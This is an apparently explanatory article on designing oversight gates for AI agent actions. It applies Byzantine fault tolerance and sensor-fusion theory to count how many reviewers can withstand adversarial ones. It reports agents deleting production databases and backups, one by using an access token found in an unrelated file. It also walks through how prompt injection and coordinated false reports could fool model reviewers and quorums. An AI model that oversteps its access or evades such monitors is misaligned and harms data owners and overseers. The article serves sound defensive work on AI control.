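# Combining Several Sources of Evidence to Approve High-Stakes AI Actions When Some Sources May Be Adversarial

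## What is an oversight gate, and how can its evidence fail?

An oversight gate is a procedure that uses reports from several sources to approve or block an action before an AI system carries it out. Sources can include sensors, logs, programs, people, or a second AI model that reviews the first one's plans. The combiner is the part of the gate that turns the reports into one decision. It may be a simple vote count, and designers normally trust it even when they do not trust the sources.

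Simple gates are already common around AI agents, programs in which a language model issues commands and acts on the results. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists the "approval gate" as a standard design. Fixed rules block the worst actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and the rest go to a human.

AI agents can now change live systems, and some have deleted important data. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change anything (Fortune, 2025). *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes that case and two later ones. An agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted the production database along with its automated snapshots. At PocketOS, an agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it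 to delete the volume that held both the database and its backups. The agents' instructions did not prevent any of these deletions, and the owners recovered their data only because a copy survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

### A request to delete a database replica

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example of a smaller deletion. In its test task, an agent asks to delete a read replica, a copy of a database that answers queries in place of the main copy. Deletion is safe only if nobody is querying the replica and it lags the main database by less than five seconds. Three queries are running, so the deletion is unsafe, but one of the three instruments gets this wrong.

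In the original task, the instruments feed model reviewers, who then vote. Suppose instead that the instruments, one model reviewer and one human approver all report directly to the gate. The number of sources, N, is then five.

| Source | What it draws on | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Query-count metric | A cloud monitoring service | 0 queries (false), which favors approval |
| Network-flow log | Traffic to and from the replica | Active client connections, which favor blocking |
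| Transaction status | The database engine itself | Active transactions, which favor blocking |
| Model reviewer | The request, plus whatever evidence it receives | Approve or block |
| Human approver | A prompt on a screen | Approve or block |

If the combiner uses a majority rule, the number of approvals required, q, is three. The faulty metric supplies one, so the deletion goes through only if the reviewer and the human both approve.

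### From generals to thermometers to AI

The theory behind such gates grew out of work on reliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of them are traitors, who may do anything. The paper sets two requirements: all loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. It notes that the second requirement is hard to formalize because it depends on defining a bad plan, and it does not attempt a definition. A gate's designers have to attempt one, and the two-part rule about queries and lag from He and Yu is an attempt for one kind of action.

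*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) extends the problem to physical sensors. Two working thermometers rarely show the same number, so voting on exact values doesn't work. Marzullo had each sensor report a range that should contain the true temperature, and worked out how to combine the ranges when some are wrong. These ideas have only recently been applied to AI. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several AI models in parallel on the same decision, so that agreement among the sound ones overrides a faulty or malicious one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a panel of AI models to review changes to cloud infrastructure before they are made.

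### Silence, honest error and adversarial reports

The mildest way for a source to fail is to send no report, for example because the server that holds the flow log has crashed. Lamport and colleagues point out that a receiver can detect a missing message only by waiting out a time limit, which requires a known maximum delay and roughly synchronized clocks. In their algorithms, a general who receives no order treats the silence as an order to retreat. The equivalent for a gate is to count a missing report as no approval.

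Marzullo drops a sensor that has detectably failed and carries on with the rest. That is sensible when a thermometer breaks, but risky when an attacker can silence a gate's sources. Suppose the metric and the reviewer approve the deletion while the other three sources block it, so the gate blocks it by three to two. If the gate drops silent sources, an attacker who knocks out the flow log and the transaction status turns this into an approval by two to one. If the gate counts silence as no approval, the attacker still has only two of the three approvals needed.

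Honest error is harder to spot, because a report does arrive and looks normal. An honest source can report a wrong finding, as with the false zero in He and Yu's task, which was a stale reading. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested automatic checkers with evidence that was out of date, came from the wrong router, or was a substitute for the real record. A checker that looked only at the content accepted all 27 bad cases, while one that also enforced the origin and freshness of each record rejected them all. The cases were replays of just three recordings, so the test demonstrates a mechanism but gives little indication of how often it causes failures.

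Model reviewers also make honest errors. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous commands that this reviewer let through. In most cases, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request from the user as permission for something much more drastic. A ticket that asks someone to "tidy up the old replicas" could lead to the same error.

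Human reviewers fail mostly by getting tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been more careless than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but real users approve 97% of permission prompts.

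An adversarial source, also called a Byzantine source, may report anything. An attacker might tamper with the metric, or plant instructions in text that the model reviewer has to read (prompt injection). Adversarial sources are most dangerous when they are coordinated. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) assumes an adversary who controls all the faulty machines together and can also delay messages between the others. Against the replica gate, such an adversary would set the metric to zero and write in the ticket that the replica was retired last week. The reviewer's approval would then appear to confirm the metric. An adversarial source can also report truthfully for months and falsely once, so a good track record is weak protection.

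A combiner cannot distinguish a zero caused by a stale cache from a zero sent by an intruder. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) separates malicious faults from nonmalicious ones, but that distinction helps in a later investigation, not at the moment of decision. This is the main argument for designing against the worst case. If a gate gives the right answer whatever k of its sources report, it also gives the right answer when those k have merely crashed or gone stale. Lamport and colleagues concede that this approach takes substantial resources. A less demanding approach assumes that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly, but in their view that assumption can't be made when extremely high reliability is required. The guarantee also fails if more than k sources are wrong, even if they are all honest.

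### False approval and false block

A gate can make a false approval, which lets an unsafe action through, or a false block, which stops a safe one. In the example, a false approval cuts off three running queries and whatever depends on them. If the replica had been idle, a false block would have meant paying for a useless machine a little longer while someone checked again.

Marzullo gives an example in which one mistake is worse than the other. A relief valve must open when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, but the sensor gives only a range, and the limit may fall inside it. Marzullo would open the valve if any value in the range is too high. The valve will sometimes open unnecessarily, but keeping it closed could cause an explosion. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse, because the readings alone can't determine that.

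Anthropic's auto mode shows what the choice looks like in numbers. The model reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The figures for dangerous actions rest on only 52 real cases.)

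Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the second stage spares users about 8,100 false blocks and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. The trade is worthwhile if a false approval does less harm than roughly 780 false blocks. That may well be true for ordinary coding, particularly since a blocked agent usually tries something safer. It looks doubtful for a production database, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes infrastructure changes in person. The paid testers' results suggest that such review helps only if users do it attentively. How attentive they are seems to depend on what they are reviewing, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests.

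A gate that always blocks never commits a false approval, but it is useless because it also blocks every safe action. On He and Yu's full set of test tasks, it would handle all 80 unsafe proposals correctly and all 40 safe ones wrongly. People would probably turn it off, too. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Requiring all five sources to approve creates a milder version of the same problem, because a single faulty source can block everything.

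A useful gate must approve safe actions when enough of its sources are working. Safety and liveness, the usual terms from distributed computing, do not cover this requirement. deVadoss and Artzt require both of a group of AI modules. Safety means that no two working modules settle on different outputs, and liveness means that they eventually decide. A group that always agrees to block meets both conditions, even though it never approves a safe action.

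### One combiner or several deciders

In the simplest setting, one trusted combiner receives every report. With only one recipient, the gate cannot contradict itself. This achieves agreement, one of the two goals Lamport and colleagues set, but a false report may still lead the combiner to accept a bad plan, which they also wanted to prevent. The gate also depends entirely on the combiner being trustworthy. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* assumes a trusted host with secure keys for the component that executes the change.

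The other setting has several deciders that must agree. A company might run two copies of the gate in different data centers so that one crash does not halt all work. Suppose the metric and the human's judgment support deletion, while the flow log and the transaction status count against it. A hijacked reviewer sends an approval to the first copy and a block to the second. Both copies count correctly, but the first gets three to two for deletion and deletes the replica, while the second gets three to two against. Avižienis et al. call this an inconsistent failure, a term they define only for systems with two or more users.

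Comparing messages may not help the two copies. If the second copy reports that it received a block from the reviewer, the first cannot tell whether the reviewer sent two different messages or the second copy is faulty. This ambiguity is central to the generals problem, and it is why agreement among deciders can require more participants than a simple vote count would. Before Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, according to a note on the paper. Unforgeable signatures reduce the difficulty because the two copies can show each other what the reviewer signed.

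Deciders can also agree on a wrong value. Lamport and colleagues' method ensures that all processors use the same input value, even if a broken device has supplied a meaningless one. If ten deciders all receive the false zero, they will agree on zero.

### Independence

Two events are statistically independent when the chance of both happening is the product of their separate chances. If you toss two coins, for example, each lands heads half the time and both land heads a quarter of the time, because knowing how one landed doesn't help you predict the other.

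If two thermometers are each wrong on one day in a hundred and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one day in ten thousand. But if they share a power supply, and half of each thermometer's bad days come from supply faults that affect both, then both are wrong on about one day in two hundred, some fifty times as often. The power supply is a shared cause, and the joint breakdown is a common-mode failure. He and Yu give a database example, in which two data services look like separate sources but query the same database.

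Castro and Liskov assume that their machines fail independently, and add that under malicious attack this holds only if operators take steps such as running different software on each machine, with a different password and a different administrator. Two papers by He and Yu disagree about whether the theory needs this assumption. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* states that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, while *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* states that its guarantees do not. The second statement is closer to the mathematics, because the theorems require that at most k sources be faulty, for whatever reason. Independence is the usual reason for believing that k is small.

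The Anthropic experiment allows a rough check of whether human and model errors are independent, because the model reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers. The model missed 116 of them. If the errors were independent, the humans would also have missed about 100 of those 116, but they missed 110. They caught the other six, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. The humans therefore did worse on the commands that the model missed, which are the ones a gate combining the two would rely on them to catch.

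In the replica example, the sources could depend on one another. Suppose the model reviewer reads the monitoring dashboard, sees zero queries and approves. The human skims the reviewer's summary and approves too. Three of the five sources, a majority, now favor deletion, but all three rely on the same stale number.

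## How many sources does a gate need to tolerate k adversarial ones?

The simplest gate has N sources that each report "approve" or "block" to one trusted combiner, which approves the action if at least q sources approve. Up to k sources are adversarial, and nobody knows which ones. Assume for now that every other source approves safe actions and blocks unsafe ones. Assume too that the combiner knows which source sent each report and counts each source once, since otherwise a single adversarial source could vote more than once.

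### Setting the approval threshold

If the action is unsafe, only adversarial sources will approve it, so it gets at most k approvals. To rule out a false approval, the gate must require q ≥ k + 1 approvals.

If the action is safe, every honest source approves it, but the adversarial ones may all refuse. That leaves N − k approvals, so a gate that never blocks a safe action needs q ≤ N − k.

Both conditions can hold only if k + 1 ≤ N − k, which means N ≥ 2k + 1. With exactly 2k + 1 sources, the only threshold that works is k + 1, a simple majority. The replica gate has five sources and requires three approvals, so it tolerates two adversarial sources as long as the other three are right.

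*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives the same count for a service that runs on several computers. With 2t + 1 computers, most outputs are correct even if t computers produce wrong ones, so users can accept the majority output. If computers can fail only by stopping, t + 1 are enough, because any output that arrives is correct. Tolerating k adversarial sources therefore takes k more sources than tolerating k that can only stop responding.

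A gate does not have to withstand as many lying approvals as refusals. With five sources, the options are:

| Approvals required (q) | Lying approvals the gate withstands | Refusals the gate withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

The two tolerances always add up to four, one less than the number of sources. For a production database, requiring four approvals may be better than three. An attacker would then have to control four sources to force a deletion, but only two to block one.

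### Why 2k sources are too few

No method of combining reports can tolerate k adversarial sources out of only 2k, because a safe action and an unsafe one can then produce identical reports. This limit applies to vote counts, and also to methods that give some sources more weight or consider how accurate each has been in the past.

Suppose a gate has four sources, any two of which may be adversarial. On Monday, the replica is idle, so deleting it is safe. The flow log and the human honestly report "approve", but an attacker controls the metric and the model reviewer and makes both report "block". On Tuesday, three queries are running, so deleting the replica is unsafe. The metric and the model reviewer honestly report "block", but an attacker controls the flow log and the human's account and makes both report "approve".

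The combiner receives the same four reports on both days, so it must make the same decision, which is either a false approval on Tuesday or a false block on Monday. The argument works for any k if we split 2k sources into two groups of k and let the attacker control one group on Monday and the other on Tuesday. It also works with fewer than 2k sources, using smaller groups.

Adding randomness doesn't help. If the combiner approves with probability p on seeing these reports, it is wrong with probability p on Tuesday and 1 − p on Monday, so on one of the two days it is wrong at least half the time. Past accuracy doesn't help either, since an attacker can report accurately until it chooses to lie. Evidence that the attacker cannot imitate would help, such as a check that the combiner itself runs on the database. But that amounts to a trusted source, and if it can settle the whole question, the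 gate hardly needs the others.

### Silent sources and unanimous approval

Suppose u honest sources are also silent, perhaps because their servers are down, and the gate counts silence as no approval. A safe action is now guaranteed only N − k − u approvals. The threshold must still be at least k + 1, so the gate needs N ≥ 2k + u + 1.

Each silent source a gate must tolerate adds one to the number of sources it needs. Each adversarial source adds two, because it can approve an unsafe action as well as refuse to approve a safe one, while a silent source can only fail to approve. Five sources can therefore handle two adversaries and no outages (with q = 3), or one adversary and two outages (with q = 2).

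*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) derives the same limits for panels of AI reviewers that approve infrastructure changes, and adds an allowance for honest reviewers that approve something unsafe. Its u includes outages as well as honest reviewers that wrongly reject a safe change, abstain, or answer in a form the gate can't count. As a result, u may be well above zero even when every server is running.

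If the only goal is to prevent false approvals, k + 1 sources are enough when the gate requires all of them to approve. At least one source is then honest and will block any unsafe action. With only k sources, all of them could be adversarial, and no rule would help.

If approval must be unanimous, a single faulty source can still block every action. That is tolerable if blocked actions go to someone who can investigate, but dangerous if the blocked action is protective, such as revoking a stolen password. A less extreme option is to require N − k approvals, the strictest threshold that k refusals can't block. He and Yu suggest either using this threshold or referring the decision to a human when the test results behind a panel's normal threshold have expired.

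### Agreement among several deciders

Everything so far depends on a trusted combiner. Without one, a hijacked reviewer can make two copies of the gate reach different decisions, as in the earlier example with two data centers. We'll call the copies East and West and assume that either might also be adversarial.

Lamport and colleagues reduce this problem to a smaller one. If all honest deciders hold the same list of reports and count them in the same way, they will reach the same decision. It is therefore enough to deliver each report so that two conditions hold:

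- All honest deciders use the same value for the report.
- If the source is honest, that value is the one it sent.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Here the reviewer is the commander and the copies of the gate are the lieutenants. At most k of these participants are adversarial, and the reviewer may be one of them.

With three participants, a single adversarial one can make this impossible. Each copy receives a verdict from the reviewer and then hears from the other copy what the reviewer told it. Consider three cases:

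| Adversarial participant | What East receives | What West receives |
|---|---|---|
| West | "Approve" from the reviewer; "it told me block" from West | (West is adversarial) |
| Reviewer | "Approve" from the reviewer; "it told me block" from West | "Block" from the reviewer; "it told me approve" from East |
| East | (East is adversarial) | "Block" from the reviewer; "it told me approve" from East |

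When West is adversarial, the reviewer is honest and has approved, so East must use "approve". When the reviewer is adversarial, East receives the same messages, so it must use "approve" again. By the same reasoning, West must use "block" whenever it receives "block" from the reviewer. The two honest copies therefore disagree when the reviewer is adversarial.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument does not rule out that East and West could expose the lie by exchanging more messages. Pease and colleagues proved rigorously that even unlimited rounds of messages would not help.

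*Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a simpler proof, and the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives a modern version of it. The adversarial participant privately runs copies of the other participants' programs, gives some of the copies the opposite input, and forwards their replies. Each honest participant then sees a conversation that could have happened if a different participant were lying.

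The result extends to any k. Suppose some method let 3k participants tolerate k adversaries. Three computers could then each simulate k participants. If one computer were adversarial, only k of the simulated participants would be, so the method would still work. The three computers would then reach agreement despite one adversary, which three participants can't do. Agreement therefore needs at least 3k + 1 participants.

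Adding a third copy of the gate, North, brings the number of participants to four, which is enough for k = 1. The reviewer sends its verdict to all three copies, and each copy forwards what it received to the other two. Each copy then has three values and takes the majority, treating any missing value as "block".

- If the reviewer is honest and North is adversarial, East has the correct value from the reviewer and again from West. North's lie loses two to one.
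- If the reviewer is adversarial, all three copies are honest and pass on what they received. They end up with the same three values and therefore the same majority, whatever the reviewer sent.

For larger k, the method of Lamport and colleagues repeats this exchange recursively over k + 1 rounds. With the minimum number of participants, the last round alone takes 6 messages for k = 1, 120 for k = 2 and 3,024 for k = 3 to deliver one source's report, although participants can combine some of these messages. A broken communication line also counts as one of the k faults, because the other participants can't distinguish it from a broken participant. Approximate agreement still requires at least 3k + 1 participants, even if generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

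Agreement also doesn't stop an adversarial copy from acting alone. If each copy holds the credentials to delete the replica, a hijacked copy can delete it without a vote. The database should therefore carry out a deletion only when at least k + 1 copies request it. A trusted component still has to count the requests, but it can be much simpler than the gate.

### What signatures change

Digital signatures let a recipient check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. Participants must know one another's verification keys in advance, an arrangement called a public-key infrastructure.

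Suppose first that communication is synchronous, meaning that every message arrives within a known time. With signatures, three participants are then enough. If East and West compare what the reviewer signed and find both an "approve" and a "block" for the same request, they know the reviewer is adversarial, and both fall back on "block". If the reviewer signed only "approve", West can't produce a signed "block" to frame it.

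Lamport and colleagues show that, with signatures, a report can be delivered consistently despite any number of adversaries. The problem is trivial with fewer than k + 2 participants, because k adversaries would leave no two honest participants who could disagree. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, likewise says that fewer than a third of the participants can be adversarial without prior setup, but that a public-key infrastructure removes this limit.

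A note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives a higher figure, 2k + 1, for signed messages. The two figures apply to different tasks. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) explains that participants can broadcast one message consistently despite any number of adversaries, but need an honest majority for "provable" agreement.

A gate usually needs provable agreement, because the database that performs the deletion takes no part in the discussion and has to check a set of signed approvals. It must require at least k + 1 signatures, so that the adversaries can't supply them all, and at most N − k, so that they can't block everything by withholding theirs. These are the same two conditions as for the trusted combiner, and they can both be met only if N is at least 2k + 1.

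Signatures do not prevent an attacker from reusing a genuine approval. If a reviewer signed "approve" for last week's deletion, the attacker could attach that message to today's. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers for this reason, while He and Yu tie each signed verdict to the exact action, the state of the system and the evidence that the reviewers received.

### What late messages change

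Real networks don't always deliver messages on time. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) covers networks where delivery time has a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit that holds only after some unknown moment. It proves that agreement under these conditions needs 3k + 1 participants to tolerate k adversarial ones, with or without signatures.

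To see why signatures stop helping, suppose that East's own evidence favors deletion, West's favors keeping the replica, and the line between them is slow. The adversarial reviewer signs "approve" for East and "block" for West. East receives nothing from West, but it can't wait forever, because West may have crashed and the gate is supposed to survive one failure. East's own evidence and the reviewer's vote both favor deletion, so East approves. West receives nothing from East and blocks for the same reason. The signed messages that would expose the reviewer arrive after both copies have decided. The copies could avoid this by always waiting for everyone, but then one crash would stop the gate, as it does under unanimity.

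The same count follows from comparing groups of approvers. Suppose there are two replicas, and deleting either one is safe but deleting both is not. A gate has three sources and requires two approvals. One honest source receives the request to delete replica A first and approves it, while the other receives the request to delete replica B first and approves that. The adversarial source approves both requests, so each has two approvals and both replicas are deleted. A single trusted combiner could prevent this by recording what it had already approved, but separate deciders may each receive only one of the requests.

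To prevent such conflicts, any two groups of q approvers must have an honest source in common, because an honest source won't approve both requests. Two groups of q out of N share at least 2q − N members, so the gate needs 2q − N > k. It also needs q ≤ N − k, so that k refusals can't block a safe action. Together these give N > 3k. With 3k + 1 sources, the threshold is 2k + 1, which for k = 1 means three approvals out of four. He and Yu also allow for u silent honest sources and get N > 3k + 2u, so tolerating each silent source now takes two more sources instead of one.

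Another post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains the difference by whether honest participants can warn one another before deciding. When messages arrive on time, one honest participant can warn all the others about a conflict, so a typical method waits for k + 1 out of 2k + 1 participants. When messages may be late, the warning might not arrive in time, so a typical method waits for 2k + 1 out of 3k + 1. Even if k of those 2k + 1 are adversarial, the remaining k + 1 are a majority of the honest participants.

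Designers who expect messages to arrive on time in most cases can accept a lower tolerance for the cases when they don't. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) considers methods with signatures that tolerate s adversaries among N participants when messages arrive on time, and a smaller number, a, when there is no limit on how long messages take. Such a method exists exactly when a + 2s < N. Six participants could therefore tolerate two adversaries when messages arrive on time and one when delays are unlimited. Tolerating two under both conditions takes seven participants.

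### The counts for one, two and three adversaries

In the rows with several deciders, the numbers include everyone who takes part in the exchange of messages.

| What the gate must do | Minimum | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted combiner: prevent false approvals only, by unanimity | k + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Trusted combiner: also approve safe actions | 2k + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| The same, with one silent honest source | 2k + 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
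| Several deciders, messages on time, no signatures | 3k + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Several deciders, messages on time, signatures: agree on what one source reported | k + 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Several deciders, messages on time, signatures: reach a decision they can prove to others | 2k + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Several deciders, messages possibly late, with or without signatures | 3k + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

A gate with five sources can therefore tolerate two adversarial ones if it has a trusted combiner, but only one if the sources have to reach a joint decision among themselves over an unreliable network. A company that can protect one small combiner well may gain more by doing so than by adding two more sources.

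### Where independence enters

These counts hold even if the adversarial sources collude. Lamport and colleagues even let traitors forge one another's signatures. At worst, collusion leads all k adversarial sources to approve the same unsafe action at once, and the threshold q ≥ k + 1 already allows for that.

Independence matters because it affects whether k is large enough. Schneider notes that engineers typically choose the number of failures to tolerate from statistics on how reliable the components are. For computers, physical and electrical separation is supposed to make failures independent. Suppose each of five sources has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The chance that three or more are compromised is about one in 100,000, so tolerating two seems more than enough. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attacker steals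 an administrator password that gives access to three of them, the chance that three or more are compromised is about a hundred times higher. The theorem is still correct, but its condition that at most k sources are adversarial fails more often than the designers expected.

Schneider defines the tolerated number over "some interval of interest", so k also depends on the length of that interval. An attacker who takes over one source a year without anyone noticing will control three of the five after three years. So k has to cover every source that an attacker has taken over and nobody has yet repaired.

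The counts also assume that the remaining sources are right. This is reasonable for the computers Schneider describes, because working copies of the same program that process the same requests in the same order must produce the same output. It is less reasonable for reviewers who exercise judgment. Lamport and colleagues let the generals vote on whether to attack, and point out that a few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, when neither decision could be called bad. That reasoning doesn't work for a gate. If four honest sources split evenly over whether queries are running, one adversarial source decides the outcome, and one of the two possible outcomes is wrong.

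The rate of false approvals also depends on whether the honest sources make errors independently. Suppose that one of five sources is adversarial, the gate requires three approvals, and each honest source wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. If the adversarial source approves an unsafe action, at least two honest sources must also approve it for the gate to let it through. If their errors are independent, the gate lets through about 1.4% of unsafe actions. If the four honest sources always make their mistakes together, it lets through 5%, the same as a single honest source would.

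He and Yu show that if nothing limits such errors, no number of reviewers is enough. Their proof resembles the one about Monday and Tuesday. The same signed approvals could accompany a valid change or an invalid one, so a rule based only on who approved can't separate the two. Adding one more honest source solves the problem in the argument about 2k sources, but not here, because every honest reviewer may be wrong. The gate needs something more, such as a trusted program that checks the action, evidence that establishes on its own that the action is valid, or a limit on how many honest reviewers will approve the same unsafe action.

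## What changes when sources report measurements instead of verdicts?

Whether the database replica is safe to delete depends partly on its lag, which instruments report in seconds. As with Marzullo's thermometers, a gate can't just count matching reports. It can't average them either, because one adversarial source can report any number and so shift the average by any amount, as Ao, Wang and colleagues point out in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*.

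Marzullo's method uses intervals instead. An interval that misses the true value counts as wrong, whatever the cause.

Intervals can also express what someone would accept. In his work on voting with intervals, Parhami distinguishes a range that must contain an unknown value from a range in which any value is acceptable. If a human approver writes that a lag of 0 to 5 seconds is fine, that range is a limit, and the combiner must not count it as a measurement.

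### How Marzullo's method combines intervals

Suppose N sources report and at most k of their intervals are wrong. The combiner takes three steps:

1. For each possible value, it counts how many of the reported intervals contain it.
2. It finds the smallest and the largest value that at least N − k intervals contain.
3. It outputs the range between those two values, called the fused interval.

At least N − k of the intervals contain the true value, so any value that lies in fewer than N − k intervals can't be the true one.

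Suppose three honest instruments report a lag of [2,5], [3,6] and [4,7] seconds, and a fourth, adversarial source reports [8,11]. With k = 1, a value qualifies only if it lies in at least three of the four intervals. Only the values from 4 to 5 do, so the fused interval is [4,5], which is narrower than any of the reported intervals. We can also identify the false report, because an interval that doesn't overlap the fused interval must be wrong.

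A false report does more damage when it overlaps the honest ones. If the fourth source reports [5,8], the values from 5 to 6 also qualify, because [3,6], [4,7] and [5,8] all contain them. The fused interval grows to [4,6], and the combiner cannot determine which report is wrong, or whether any is.

Sometimes the qualifying values form separate ranges. With a fourth report of [5.5,8.5], they run from 4 to 5 and from 5.5 to 6. Marzullo includes the gap to keep the output a single range, so the fused interval is again [4,6], even though the values between 5 and 5.5 are impossible.

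### Containing the true value and staying narrow

For any k below N, the fused interval contains the true value as long as no more than k reports are wrong. Rushby (2002) checked the proof by computer in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*.

An interval that contains the true value is of little use if it is very wide, and limiting its width takes more sources. Suppose k is 2 and there are four sources, so a value qualifies if two reports contain it. Two adversarial sources that both report [1000,1001] then extend the fused interval to 1001.

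If the number of sources, N, is greater than 2k, the fused interval is no wider than at least one report. At least N − k reports contain the lower end of the fused interval, and at least N − k contain the upper end. Since there are only N reports, at least N − 2k contain both ends, and therefore the whole fused interval.

But that report may come from an adversarial source. Suppose three sources report [2,5], [4,7] and [2,7], where the last is adversarial and k is 1. A value now has to fall within two reports, so the fused interval is [2,7], which is five seconds wide, while each honest report is only three. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee prove a looser limit that depends only on honest reports in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*. If k is below N/2, the fused interval is no wider than the sum of the widths of the two widest honest intervals, which here is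 six seconds.

If N is greater than 3k, more than k reports contain the whole fused interval. At least one of those reports is honest, so the fused interval is no wider than that report. Marzullo makes the stronger claim, repeated by Rushby and by Ao and colleagues, that the fused interval is no wider than the (k + 1)-th narrowest honest report. This is slightly wrong. If k = 1, the honest reports are [0,1], [1,2] and [0,2], and the adversarial report is [−10,10], then the fused interval is [0,2], which has width 2, but the second-narrowest honest report has width 1. Counting the reports that contain the whole fused interval supports a bound of the (2k + 1)-th narrowest honest report instead.

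The report [2,7] in the three-source example contains the true lag but is too wide. Schmid and Schossmaier (2001), in *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition*, count such reports separately from false ones. To keep the result within at least one honest interval, a gate needs two extra sources for each report that misses the true value and three for each report that is too wide. Tolerating one of each takes 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 sources. If the combiner is given each instrument's expected precision, it can reject reports that are too wide, which removes the kind of fault that requires more extra sources.

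Marzullo also gives a reason to use more than the minimum of 2k + 1 sources. With exactly 2k + 1 sources and no detectably wrong report, the fused interval is at least as wide as the narrowest reported interval, but with one more source it can be narrower than all of them.

### Approving only if the whole interval is safe

A gate can approve an action only if every value in the fused interval is safe. In Marzullo's example, a catalyst must not enter a vessel until the pressure passes a minimum, so the controller injects it only if every pressure in the interval is above that minimum.

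Suppose the limit on the replica's lag is 5.5 seconds. When the adversarial source reports [8,11], the fused interval is [4,5] and the gate approves the deletion. When it reports [5,8], the fused interval is [4,6] and the gate blocks the deletion, which is a false block because the true lag is at most 5 seconds. The adversarial source can't cause a false approval, because the gate approves only when every value in the fused interval is within the limit, and the interval always contains the true lag.

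Ivanov and colleagues designed a system for vehicles that raises an alarm if any value in the fused interval is unsafe. They therefore assume that an attacker tries to make the interval as wide as possible without exposing the compromised sensors.

The honest reports limit how far such an attacker can push the upper end of the fused interval. At least N − k reports must contain that endpoint, and at most k of those are adversarial, so at least N − 2k honest reports must contain it. With four sources and k = 1, that means two honest reports. The honest upper ends are 5, 6 and 7, so the fused interval can't extend beyond 6, and the attacker's report of [5,8] extends it to 6. In the three-source example, only one honest report is needed, so the fused interval can reach 7.

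If k is below N/2, adversarial sources can cause a false block only when at least one honest interval reaches the limit. More precise instruments therefore reduce false blocks without allowing any false approvals.

Measurements require as many sources as verdicts do. With k + 1 sources, the fused interval runs from the lowest reported value to the highest, so the gate approves only if every reported interval lies entirely on the safe side, which is the same as requiring unanimity. With 2k + 1 sources, the gate also always approves when every honest interval lies on the safe side.

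Some sources are more valuable to an attacker than others. Ivanov and colleagues assume that each sensor's interval has a known, fixed width. They prove that compromising the least precise sensors doesn't make the worst case any worse, because those sensors could have reported the same unhelpful ranges honestly. Compromising the most precise sensors does the most harm, so designers should protect them first.

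The order of reporting also matters if sources can see one another's reports, because the last source can place its interval where it does the most damage. Ivanov and colleagues calculated the average width of the fused interval for many sets of three to five sensors. In one set, four sensors had intervals 5 units wide, the fifth had an interval 20 units wide, and the attacker controlled two of the five. The average width was 6.7 units when the most precise sensors reported first and 10.3 when they reported last. Reporting the most precise first was never worse on average in any set they tried. A gate could go further and hide each source's report from the others until all have arrived.

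### Old readings, missing reports and imperfect error ranges

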